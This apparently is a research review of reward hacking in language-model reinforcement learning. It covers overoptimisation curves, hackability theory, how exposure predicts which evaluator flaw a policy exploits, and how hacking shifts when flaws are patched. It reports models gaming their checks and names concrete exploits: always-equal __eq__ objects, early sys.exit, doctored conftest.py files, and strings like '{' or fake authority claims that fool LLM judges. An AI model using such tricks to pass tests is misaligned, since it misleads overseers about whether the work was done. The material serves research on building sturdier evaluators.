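# How reward hacking shifts when the evaluator changes

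## Proxy reward, gold reward and the gap between them

In reward hacking, a system trained by reinforcement learning scores well with its evaluator but fails at the task the score was supposed to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Language models do similar things, such as writing padded answers that score well with a reward model, or programs that pass the tests without solving the problem. The usual remedy is to fix the evaluator and continue training. This sometimes stops the hacking, but sometimes the system exploits another flaw instead. Most of the controlled evidence on this comes from small and mid-sized open models in coding, mathematics and preference training, and the results may differ for the largest systems.

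The policy, π, is the system being trained. Given a task x, it produces an output a with probability π(a | x); for a language model, x is a prompt and a is a whole response. The evaluator assigns the training reward. It can be a test suite, a rule, a language-model judge, or a reward model trained to predict human preferences. Its score is the proxy reward, R. The gold reward, R*, represents the true objective, which is normally unavailable during training. Researchers can plot R* only by building a second, better evaluator and keeping it out of the training loop.

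*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) uses the task of returning a list of numbers in ascending order as an illustration. Suppose the training harness runs ten tests, a complete harness runs twenty, and each score is the share of tests passed. Four programs might then score as follows (the four categories are from the paper, but the numbers are invented).

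| Program | R | R* | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the built-in sorting function | 1.0 | 1.0 | Honest solution |
| Sorts, but drops repeated numbers, which no training test contains | 1.0 | 0.6 | Partly correct solution |
| Returns an object that claims equality with anything | 1.0 | 0.0 | Hack |
| Returns the list unchanged | 0.2 | 0.15 | Ordinary failure |

The hack exploits how Python checks equality. When a test compares the program's result with the expected list, Python calls the result's `__eq__` method. If the program returns an object whose `__eq__` method always returns `True`, the test passes even though the program hasn't sorted anything.

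Beigi and colleagues count an output as a hack when its proxy reward R is at or above one threshold and its gold reward R* is at or below another. Their experiments set these thresholds at 0.8 and 0.1. The hack rate H is the share of the policy's sampled outputs that meet both conditions. The thresholds are conventions, and they affect H. A program that passes 15 per cent of the complete tests by hard-coding a few common answers would count as partly correct, not as a hack, which makes H a conservative measure of exploitation.

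A proxy-gold gap is a set of outputs that score well on the proxy and badly on the gold reward. The always-equal objects are one such gap. Beigi and colleagues deliberately built two more into their harness. A program can call `sys.exit` to end the run before any test fails, or supply a `conftest.py` file, which the test framework loads automatically and which can alter the reported results. Outputs that use the same flaw form an exploit family.

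### Training against a reward

In each round of reinforcement learning, the policy produces outputs for a batch of tasks, the evaluator scores them, and a weight update makes the high-scoring outputs more probable and the low-scoring ones less probable. None of these steps uses R*. The update works only on outputs the policy has sampled, so an exploit has to turn up at least once before training can reinforce it directly.

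Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that Beigi and colleagues use, samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and scores each one against the others. In the standard form, an output's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and the update raises the probability of outputs in proportion to their advantage. If seven of eight attempts at a hard problem fail with R = 0 and the other passes by hacking with R = 1, the hack's advantage is about 2.65 and each failure's is about −0.38. If the other seven attempts pass legitimately, as they might on an easy problem, every advantage is zero and the update does not reinforce the hack. GRPO therefore reinforces hacking most on tasks that the policy cannot yet solve.

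Many training runs also subtract a KL penalty, which holds the policy close to its starting distribution π₀. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of log(π / π₀). It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy shifts towards outputs that used to be rare. In the form that Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give in their survey, training maximises

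expected R − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this expression has a simple form: π(a | x) is proportional to π₀(a | x) · exp(R / λ). Two outputs with equal proxy reward thus keep the ratio of probabilities that they had at the start, whatever their gold rewards. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it offers little protection against a hack that the starting policy already produces often.

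### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure carefully how much gold reward a language model policy loses as its proxy reward rises. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each, and tracked the gold score.

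They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's weights alone: it draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which amounts to a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n from the starting policy. The other way was reinforcement learning with Proximal Policy Optimization, an older relative of GRPO, with no KL penalty in most runs. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence and setting the starting policy's gold score to zero, they found that these curves fit:

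- best-of-n: R*(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R*(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Under both methods the gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps climbing. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at the origin, so Gao and colleagues do not expect it to hold there. They chose the form of the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it also fit the data when they checked it at n = 60,000.

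Selecting outputs by a noisy score explains part of the gap, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. Under the noise that Gao and colleagues assume, this slows the rise of gold reward but cannot reverse it. They attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data, where the link between the two scores weakens. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so gold reward declined later and more gently. In their runs, the KL penalty did not increase gold reward at a given KL distance and acted like stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

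The experiment has two limits that matter when evaluators change. The gold model is a learned model, so the experiment doesn't capture any mismatch between its scores and what people want. Gao and colleagues also judged their models too weak to actively manipulate the proxy, and cautioned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

The same pattern appears when the evaluator is a test suite. Beigi and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on their leaky harness. The proxy pass rate rose to 0.86, while the gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, with H approaching 0.65. These smooth averages obscure a change in the mix of outputs, as hacks replace genuine solutions.

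Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model a policy with a KL budget K, guided by M pairwise comparisons, can gain at most

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

in gold reward, where σ is the spread of gold rewards among responses and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. There are two ceilings in this formula. While K is small, the gain can grow with √K, as in the early part of the older curve. Once K passes roughly log(pM), the comparisons hold no more information to exploit, and further optimisation risks a loss. The safe amount of optimisation therefore depends on the data, but only logarithmically: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by about 40 per cent.

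Their experiments used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, with noiseless labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variance in peak gold reward, against 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. A log M curve fit almost as well, at 99.0 per cent, but √(log M) fit better for the larger proxies with noiseless labels. A bigger limitation is that Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, but did not train a policy by reinforcement learning. Every response they scored came from the starting policy, so exploits that emerge only during training could not appear.

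### Why a safe proxy is hard to find

Skalse and colleagues asked when a designer can find a proxy that is simpler than the true objective but never misleading. They call two reward functions, R and R*, hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies that R and R* rank in opposite orders by expected reward. Otherwise, the functions are unhackable.

Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen is unhackable if the robot can only clean a room or leave it, but hackable if the robot can clean a room with some probability. A robot that cleans only the attic, 60 per cent of the time, scores 0.6 on both the proxy and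 the true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 50 per cent of the time scores lower on the proxy, at 0.5, but higher on the true reward, at 1.5.

The general theorem has the same logic. It applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to sets of policies that contain an open set, which means roughly that some policy in the set can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same value. This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two nontrivial linear functions do not point the same way, a step in some direction raises one and lowers the other, and an open set contains such a step. The result still holds when only policies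 that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or nearly deterministic, are considered, because these sets also contain open sets.

Finite sets of policies are the exception: they do allow a non-trivial unhackable proxy that differs from the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result slightly by requiring that the policies' visit frequencies, described above, do not all lie on one line.

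The theorem may not cover language models. A language model has far fewer weights than there are combinations of prompt and response, so the policies it can represent need not contain an open set. If they don't, the theorem strongly suggests that the proxy is hackable but doesn't prove it. The definition of hackability also counts a policy with a low proxy score and a high gold score as readily as the reverse, though training on the proxy is unlikely to find the first kind. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked.

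A later definition, from Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's *Correlated Proxies* (2024), is closer to practice. It starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy. In the wording of *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), that proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. If the reference is the starting policy, the corresponding point on Gao and colleagues' curve is where the gold score drops below zero, well past the peak.

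### The geometry of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Skalse and colleagues show that the proxy and gold rewards can diverge, and Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the two often rise together first. They represent each policy by its discounted visit counts. The possible counts form a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Each reward function is a direction in this space, and training moves the policy roughly along the direction that raises the proxy fastest. As long as the policy is in the interior and the angle between the two reward directions is below 90 degrees, every step that raises the proxy also raises the gold reward. When the path meets a face, it has to bend along it. The new direction still raises the proxy but may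 lower the gold reward, and the same can happen at each further face.

A toy case shows how gold reward can rise and then fall as proxy reward increases. Suppose one prompt has four possible outputs: an honest attempt that scores 0.8 on both evaluators, hacks A and B that each score 1 on the proxy and 0 on gold, and a failure that scores 0 on both. Their starting probabilities are 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.80. Following the steepest increase in proxy reward first moves probability from the failure to the other three outputs, which raises gold reward from 0.08 to about 0.17. Once the failure has no probability left, proxy reward can increase only by moving probability from the honest attempt to the hacks, and gold reward falls to zero.

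Karwowski and colleagues looked for such drops in small simulated worlds (grids, trees and random transition tables) and found them in 19.3 per cent of their experiments. Drops were less common when the angle between the rewards was small. For designers who can bound that angle, they derived a stopping rule. The rule removed every drop but reduced the reward by an average of 10 to 44 per cent, depending on the environment.

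In the toy case, training ends with a mixture of A and B, and the proxy is equally high for any mixture of the two. If the developer then patches A so that it scores zero, the steepest route from an even mixture moves probability from A to B and to honest attempts in a ratio of two to one. Gold reward recovers to about 0.13. Once A is gone, probability moves from honest attempts to B, and gold reward returns to zero.

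Real evaluators are likely to resemble this case, but with more than two hacks. Wang and colleagues describe an evaluator as a compression that gives many different behaviours the same score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may score the same. A repaired evaluator is still a compression. Where the conditions of Skalse and colleagues' theorem hold, it is also still hackable, unless the repair has made it trivial or made it rank policies exactly as the true reward does. Which gap the policy exploits next depends on how often it already produces each exploit and how reliably the evaluator accepts it. Neither quantity appears in the theorem or in the overoptimisation curve.

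## How training selects one gap among several

An exploit spreads the way an honest solution does. The policy samples it, the evaluator accepts it, and the update makes it more common. An exploit family's exposure is how often the first two steps happen together at the start of training. It equals the family's propensity (the share of the starting policy's outputs that belong to it) multiplied by its false-positive rate (the share of those outputs that the evaluator wrongly accepts). Suppose each training step uses 256 outputs. A family that makes up 2 per cent of outputs and passes 60 per cent of the time receives about three rewards per step. One that makes up 0.5 per cent and passes 90 per cent of the time receives about one. If each reward reinforces either family equally, the more common family should take hold first, even though the evaluator is worse at catching the other.

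### Predicting the first exploit

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this prediction by training a policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with integer answers. The evaluator was a language-model judge that compared the policy's answer with a reference answer. Some of these judges accept text that contains no answer. Lyu and colleagues used 14 families of such text, including a lone "{", the opening words "Thought process:", the word "True" and claims that the answer is correct. They measured each judge's false-positive rates on 471 problems and estimated the policy's propensities from 4,000 sampled outputs at each of two difficulty levels. A rule-based checker not used in training supplied the gold labels.

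The original policy almost never produced these strings. Only 19 of its 174,760 responses belonged to any of the 14 families, so they would have earned fewer than 0.03 rewards per step even if the judge had accepted every one. To make the strings more common before reinforcement learning, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by exploit strings. Each family made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 per cent of the examples. These percentages rotated across three versions of the policy, so every family appeared at each percentage once, regardless of how often the judges accepted it.

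The main experiment had 36 GRPO runs and seven judges of 0.5 to 35 billion parameters. The 24 core runs trained each of the three seeded policies against each of four judges, once on hard problems and once on easy ones. Nine more runs used three held-out judges on hard problems, and three control runs used policies without seeded exploits. Each run lasted 300 steps, with eight outputs for each of 32 prompts per step and no KL penalty. A family counted as exploited when wrong outputs from that family that the judge accepted had risen, as a share of all outputs, by at least five percentage points at two consecutive evaluations.

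The policy exploited at least one family in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first family it exploited had the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. That family had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of those runs, the highest propensity in only 2, and neither in 5.

Exposure also separated the families that the policy exploited from those it did not. The standard measure of this separation, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen exploited family scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is chance. On the core runs, AUROC was 0.974 for exposure, 0.937 for the false-positive rate alone and 0.847 for propensity alone. Exposure did only modestly better than the false-positive rate, probably because many false-positive rates were zero and both scores ranked those families last.

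A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether the policy would exploit it (AUROC 0.379). R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B was more accurate than the model it was fine-tuned from (0.979 against 0.933), but it accepted "{" as an answer on 63 per cent of problems, against 13 per cent for the original. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

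Exposure also predicted when exploitation began, and doubling it roughly halved the number of steps before that point. In Lyu and colleagues' fit, a family that starts with two rewards per step takes hold near step 138, and one that starts with four takes hold near step 67. This would be expected if a family needs a roughly fixed number of rewards to take hold. In the main runs, families had collected between 234 and 804 rewards by the time they took hold. No family that started below 1.92 rewards per step took hold within 300 steps.

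In the main runs, exploit strings replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which is an obvious weakness. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more experiments in which they seeded only two families, at 3 to 3.8 per cent of the examples in total. They chose pairs in which one family had the higher propensity and the other the higher false-positive rate, and recorded their predictions before training. The table gives the first run of each pair, with exposure in rewards per step.

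| Judge | Family | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes |
| | Claim of correctness with a sham explanation | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Yes |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of correctness with a sham explanation | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes |
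| | Imitation of a system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | |

The family with the higher exposure was exploited first in all six runs. Predictions based on the false-positive rate alone would have picked the wrong family in four of them, and predictions based on propensity alone would have done so in the other two. Exploitation always began within the predicted window but before its centre, at 62 to 73 per cent of the predicted step.

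These results are strong evidence that exposure matters, but they come from a narrow setting. Lyu and colleagues trained one small policy for 300 steps on one kind of task, and the 12 main runs with exploitation started from only three fine-tuned policies. The seeding also made the exploits common enough to find, so the experiment provides little evidence about how such behaviour arises naturally or whether a longer run would uncover rarer families. The statistical support for propensity's causal role is also weaker than the headline result suggests. In the core runs, exploitation rose from none of 112 judge-and-family pairs at the lowest dose to 2 at the middle dose and 7 at the highest, but the test for this trend just missed significance (p = 0.056). Exposure also describes the starting policy, so it predicts the first exploit but not necessarily any later one.

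### Why hard prompts matter

In the core runs, the policy exploited the judge in 7 of 12 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 matching runs on easy ones. Some families did not spread on easy problems despite exposures as high as 9.4 rewards per step. The judges accepted 14.7 per cent of exploit strings on both sets, so they were no stricter on easy problems. The difference comes from how GRPO scores each output against its group, and the size of the difference can be calculated.

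Take a group of eight outputs in which the evaluator accepts a share q. Accepted outputs score 1 and the rest score 0, so the group's mean is q. An accepted output is therefore 1 − q above the mean. The sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight, is √(8q(1 − q)/7). Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the advantage of an accepted output:

(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

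(The earlier example of one accepted output in eight divided by eight, which gives 2.65. This version gives 2.47.)

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20 per cent of outputs on hard problems and about 64 per cent on easy ones. An accepted output's advantage is about 1.87 at q = 0.2 and about 0.70 at q = 0.64, so the same accepted exploit pushes the policy about 2.7 times as hard on a hard problem as on an easy one.

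Exploits that fail to fool the judge are also penalized more on easy prompts. A rejected output has an advantage of about −0.47 on hard prompts, where the judge accepts a fraction q = 0.2 of the policy's outputs, and −1.25 on easy prompts, where q = 0.64. If the judge accepts a family of exploits with probability f, the family's average advantage is proportional to f − q, so the family gains only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's outputs in general. A family with f = 0.61 has an average advantage of about 0.96 on the hard prompts and −0.06 on the easy ones, where honest work earns a reward more reliably.

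This suggests a better score than exposure alone. Lyu and colleagues multiplied propensity by the average advantage and obtained an AUROC of 0.993 on the core runs. The improvement came mostly from the easy problems, where exposure had overestimated the risk. The calculation assumes that every group has the average acceptance rate, but real groups vary. The easy and hard problems also came from different mixtures of sources. The gap in acceptance rates remained within a single source, but Lyu and colleagues did not repeat the training runs with problems from one source only.

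Learning stops when the evaluator accepts everything. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request. One of their evaluators checked only whether the explanation contained the right decision. Almost every output soon did, and 137 of 150 training steps produced no learning signal. This check did not distinguish good explanations from bad ones, but it hardly pushed the model towards either.

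### A worked example with a KL penalty

Lyu and colleagues used no KL penalty. With one, training that reached its optimum would give each output a final share proportional to its starting share times exp(R/λ), as in the formula given earlier. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this from the condition that R − λ log(π/π₀) is the same for all outputs at the optimum.

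The numbers in this example are invented. A prompt has four possible outputs: an honest solution, exploit A, exploit B and a failure. The evaluator gives the first three a reward of 1 and the failure 0. With λ = 0.2, training multiplies the weight of every rewarded output by exp(5), or about 148, then rescales the shares to add up to one. The table shows a hard task, where the policy starts with an honest share of 0.1 per cent, and an easier one, where it starts with 20 per cent. "A blocked" means that exploit A now scores 0.

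| Output | Hard: start | Hard: trained | Hard: A blocked | Easier: start | Easier: trained | Easier: A blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.1% | 3.1% | 7.9% | 20.0% | 86.9% | 95.1% |
| Exploit A | 2.0% | 61.4% | 1.1% | 2.0% | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| Exploit B | 0.5% | 15.4% | 39.4% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| Failure | 97.4% | 20.2% | 51.7% | 77.5% | 2.3% | 2.5% |

On the hard task, A ends near 61 per cent and B near 15 per cent. Blocking A raises B to about 39 per cent, which an observer could describe as the policy switching to another exploit. The calculation produces this shift from starting shares and rewards alone, without any representation of the evaluator inside the policy, so a shift from A to B is not by itself evidence that a policy models the evaluator.

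The easier task has the same exploits and evaluator, but honest solutions dominate before and after the repair. The final mix depends on how common each rewarded output was at the start. The ratio of B to honest solutions stays constant during training, at five to one on the hard task and one to 40 on the easier task.

The results depend heavily on the reference distribution for the KL penalty. The figures in the table are for a penalty that still uses the original policy as its reference after the developer blocks A. If the developer instead uses the trained policy as the new reference, B starts from its inflated share in that policy. On the hard task, B then rises to about 81 per cent and honest work to 16 per cent.

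### When a hack gains on a correct answer

Outputs with equal reward are guaranteed to keep their starting probability ratio only at the optimum of the KL-penalized objective. Real training takes a finite number of gradient steps, often with a weak KL penalty or none, so the ratio can drift.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give the rate of drift for a simple policy that has separate parameters for each prompt. If two outputs with shares π₁ and π₂ earn the same reward, the logarithm of π₁/π₂ changes at a rate proportional to

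(π₁ − π₂)(1 − V),

where V is the probability that the evaluator accepts an output. The more common output pulls ahead for as long as failures remain. Policy gradients have this effect because the policy samples the common output more often and so reinforces it more often.

This rule gives a much more lopsided result when applied to the hard task above, with one adjustable parameter per output and no KL penalty. By the time failures have fallen to 20 per cent, A has about 77 per cent, B 2 per cent and honest work 0.3 per cent. The ratio of A to B has grown from 4 to about 36. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of concentration to the expected-reward objective itself, with the KL penalty only as a counterweight. The concentration fits the judge experiments, in which one family usually crowded out the others.

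In a neural network, outputs also share weights, so reinforcing one changes the probability of others. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when hacks gain on correct answers under these conditions. They assume that the evaluator accepts every correct output and that training follows the exact gradient of the proxy reward. Let G, H and N stand for correct outputs, hacks and rejected outputs. For each group, let s be the direction in weight space that raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest, and let h be the share of accepted outputs that are hacks. This share grows if and only if

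(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + h ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

Moya and colleagues call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when the change that favours correct outputs over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct outputs. For example, correct programs might be shorter than failed ones, and hacks shorter still. A policy that learns to write shorter programs may then gain more hacks than solutions. If hacks are instead longer than solutions, learning to write shorter programs favours solutions over hacks.

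The other term, hack bias, is never negative and grows with h when the directions stay the same. Part of the reward comes from hacks, so they shape part of the update, and their influence grows as they spread. This can become a feedback loop, but a leakage term that is negative enough will stop it. The condition applies only at one moment, because the directions change as the weights do.

The number of correct outputs can increase even as hacks make up a larger share of accepted outputs, if total acceptance rises quickly enough. It falls only when the loss from the larger share of hacks exceeds the gain from higher acceptance. Moya and colleagues also prove that it is impossible to determine which case holds from training rewards and samples alone, without information about correctness from outside the evaluator. An exposure audit needs the same kind of information, because measuring a false-positive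 rate requires knowing which outputs are wrong.

### Which evaluator errors training amplifies

Whether a policy can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs. If an evaluator always accepts wrong answers that contain a certain word, the policy can learn to use that word, whereas randomly flipped verdicts don't reliably favor any kind of output. Gupta and Joshi (2026) found this pattern across the 58 studies surveyed in *Checking the Checkers*. Random errors mostly slowed learning, while false positives that the policy could trigger led to plateaus or collapse. The evidence is narrow, though, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a model from the Qwen family.

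In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to add and subtract strings of decimal numbers, using a checker with built-in errors that the policies could trigger. One version of the checker accepted any output containing the word "Certainly", and another accepted any output containing "python". Under "Certainly", the policy put the word at the start of otherwise normal reasoning, and its true accuracy levelled off below that of a policy trained with a correct checker. Under "python", the policy wrote code that it could not run and then made up the result. Gupta and Joshi put its final accuracy at 0.6 per cent, against 85.6 per cent with a correct checker.

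Both words guaranteed a reward, so the false-positive rate cannot explain the difference. Egashira and colleagues explain it with what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage, under gold reward, of outputs that contain a trigger. They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. Phrases that were common at the start caused collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and usually a plateau when it was positive. Rare phrases could spread along with correct reasoning when their conditional advantage was positive, but tended to disappear when it was negative, because the policy learned to solve the problems before it found the trigger often enough. Exposure helps predict whether an exploit spreads, but the damage also depends on what else the policy does when it uses the exploit.

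Reducing a checker's errors can even lower the policy's final accuracy. Egashira and colleagues tested another checker that accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct number. The policies learned to give approximate answers, and their accuracy levelled off. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the correct number, it made fewer errors at the start, but final accuracy was lower, especially for the larger model. This is probably because the one-sided checker consistently pushed the policy's answers in one direction.

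Arunkumar and colleagues found a similar mismatch in experiments on explaining access decisions. They measured each evaluator's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. An evaluator that checked only whether the cited reasons were sufficient for the decision had a selection error of 0.21. The policy learned to pad its explanations by citing nearly every reason, which is always sufficient. Its proxy reward reached 0.94 while its gold reward fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Random misreading of 30 per cent of the possible reasons gave a higher selection error, 0.31, but training against random misreading weakened learning without causing padding. An evaluator that checked only the decision had the highest selection error, 0.50, and the policy mostly stopped learning from it, as described above. Padding appeared only when the evaluator overrated a behaviour that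 the policy could easily produce, so the direction of the error mattered as well as its size. The harm from the sufficiency evaluator recurred in all ten replication runs, but its size varied.

Searching an evaluator for errors covers only part of the risk. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generated wrong answers automatically and found that a deliberately careless mathematics checker accepted 83 per cent of them. A simple search over answer templates reached an average reward of 0.97, while a stricter checker accepted only 15 per cent of the resulting answers. But the pool of templates already contained the exploits, so the test measures what an evaluator will accept, not how often a particular policy would produce such answers.

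The same wrong answer can also spread from one prompt to another. Li and colleagues studied this with a tiny transformer and 64 single-digit multiplication problems, for which they could compute the probability of every possible answer. The evaluator accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem, so the number of evaluator errors stayed the same. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, hacks made up 12.8 per cent of accepted outputs, averaged over the problems. After training, this fell to 2.5 per cent when each problem had a different wrong answer, but ended at 16.0 per cent on average when all 64 shared one.

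The problems share the same weights, so rewarding a wrong answer on one problem makes that answer more likely on others, and rejecting it makes it less likely. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems that shared the wrong answer made almost no difference. They derive an approximate rule that a wrong answer gains on the correct one when the share of its probability on problems where the evaluator accepts it exceeds the policy's overall acceptance rate. They weight each problem by how strongly learning carries over from it. This resembles the condition f > q in the judge study, where an exploit also has to do better than the average output.

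At 10 of 11 training settings, hacking increased with the number of problems that shared the wrong answer; training broke down at the other. But whether hacking ended above or below its starting level depended on the learning rate. The average of 16.0 per cent came from ten runs that ranged from 2 to 56 per cent, with a median below the starting level.

When a developer can fix only some of an evaluator's errors, which ones they fix can matter a great deal. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors, and true accuracy after training differed by up to 38 percentage points. They recommend starting with the wrong answers that the policy already repeats across many prompts.

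## What the policy does when a gap is closed

Li and colleagues made their repairs before training began. But a developer may not notice an exploit until the policy already relies on it, and then has to patch the evaluator. Beigi and colleagues recreated this situation by taking a policy that was partway through learning to hack, closing some of its exploits and continuing to train it.

### Closing two exploits out of three

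Their policy was Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open coding model with 14 billion parameters. They trained it with GRPO on about 3,200 problems from CodeContests, a collection of programming-competition tasks. Its prompt contained only the problem statement, without tests or any hint of the harness's weaknesses. Its reward came from the leaky harness described earlier, which passes solutions that use an always-equal object, an early exit or a doctored configuration file.

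The baseline run left all three flaws open and followed the overoptimisation pattern described earlier. At first, most of the accepted programs were full solutions. Programs that passed the training tests but only some of the complete tests then became more common, and hacks eventually overtook both. Beigi and colleagues count hacking as sustained from the first of two consecutive evaluations with a hack rate of at least 0.25, which came near step 164. The rate levelled off near 0.65.

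Model size made a large difference to the hack rate. Under the same training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters ended at 0.08, while one with 7 billion from the same family ended at 0.48. Base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama and OLMo families ended between 0.45 and 0.50, so the behaviour is not limited to one family.

Near step 180, when the hack rate was about 0.40 and still rising, Beigi and colleagues copied the policy and trained each copy against a different reward. For three of the copies, they repaired two of the harness's three flaws, leaving a different one open each time. They kept the ordinary tests the same and did not tell the policy about the change. Sixty steps later, hacks that used the remaining flaw made up 61 per cent of outputs when that flaw was the equality check, 54 per cent when it was the configuration file and 49 per cent when it was the early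 exit. These made up 85 to 91 per cent of each copy's hacks. The rest could be programs that exploit another weakness, such as a missing test, or attempts to use a repaired flaw that were still counted as hacks.

Closing two of the three flaws therefore did little to reduce hacking. The remaining family alone reached 75 to 94 per cent of the hack rate for all three combined in the baseline run.

Beigi and colleagues call this shift retargeting. As in the worked example with exploits A and B, it need not mean that the policy worked out what had changed. All three flaws had been open for 180 steps, so the policy could already have sampled each exploit and earned reward from it. After the patch, only one exploit still earned reward. How much it had to grow depends on its starting share. A family at 20 per cent of outputs has to triple to reach 60 per cent, while one at 2 per cent has to grow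 thirtyfold. The policy's answers to direct questions about the surviving exploit did change before its behaviour did, but that is a different kind of evidence.

Another copy trained against a harness with all three flaws repaired. This branch could have shown a policy finding a new exploit after losing every old one. In discussing it, Beigi and colleagues give a probe score but no hack rate, so the result is not evidence that the policy found a fourth exploit, and it does not show how much honest work came back. They acknowledge that a controlled set of known flaws may not capture the variety of real reward hacking.

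### Closing a gap before training starts

Lyu and colleagues simulated a perfect patch in experiments with language-model judges. They repeated four of their runs on hard problems with a rule that rejected one family of exploit strings, whatever the judge's verdict. The rule applied from the first step, so the policy never earned a reward from the blocked family. They chose runs in which exposure and the false-positive rate alone predicted different families under the rule, and recorded their predictions before training.

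The policy exploited the judge in all four runs. Exposure correctly predicted the family that the policy exploited first in three of them, propensity alone in two and the false-positive rate alone in none. This is a weaker test of retargeting than three correct predictions out of four would suggest. In two of those three runs, Lyu and colleagues had blocked the family with the highest false-positive rate but left open the one that the policy had exploited first in the original run. The policy exploited that same family first again, as exposure predicted.

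The other two runs blocked the original winner. With R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B as the judge, the family with the next-highest exposure took its place, as predicted. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the judge, the prediction failed. Imitations of a system message had the highest remaining exposure, but the judge accepted them only 30 per cent of the time, slightly more often than it accepted the starting policy's outputs overall (26 per cent). GRPO rewards a family only for beating that average, so the imitations hardly spread. A claim of authority, which ranked third by exposure, won instead. Multiplying propensity by average advantage did not predict the winner either. That score was highest for a claim of correctness with a sham explanation, which had almost the same exposure as the winner (2.15 rewards per step against 2.04).

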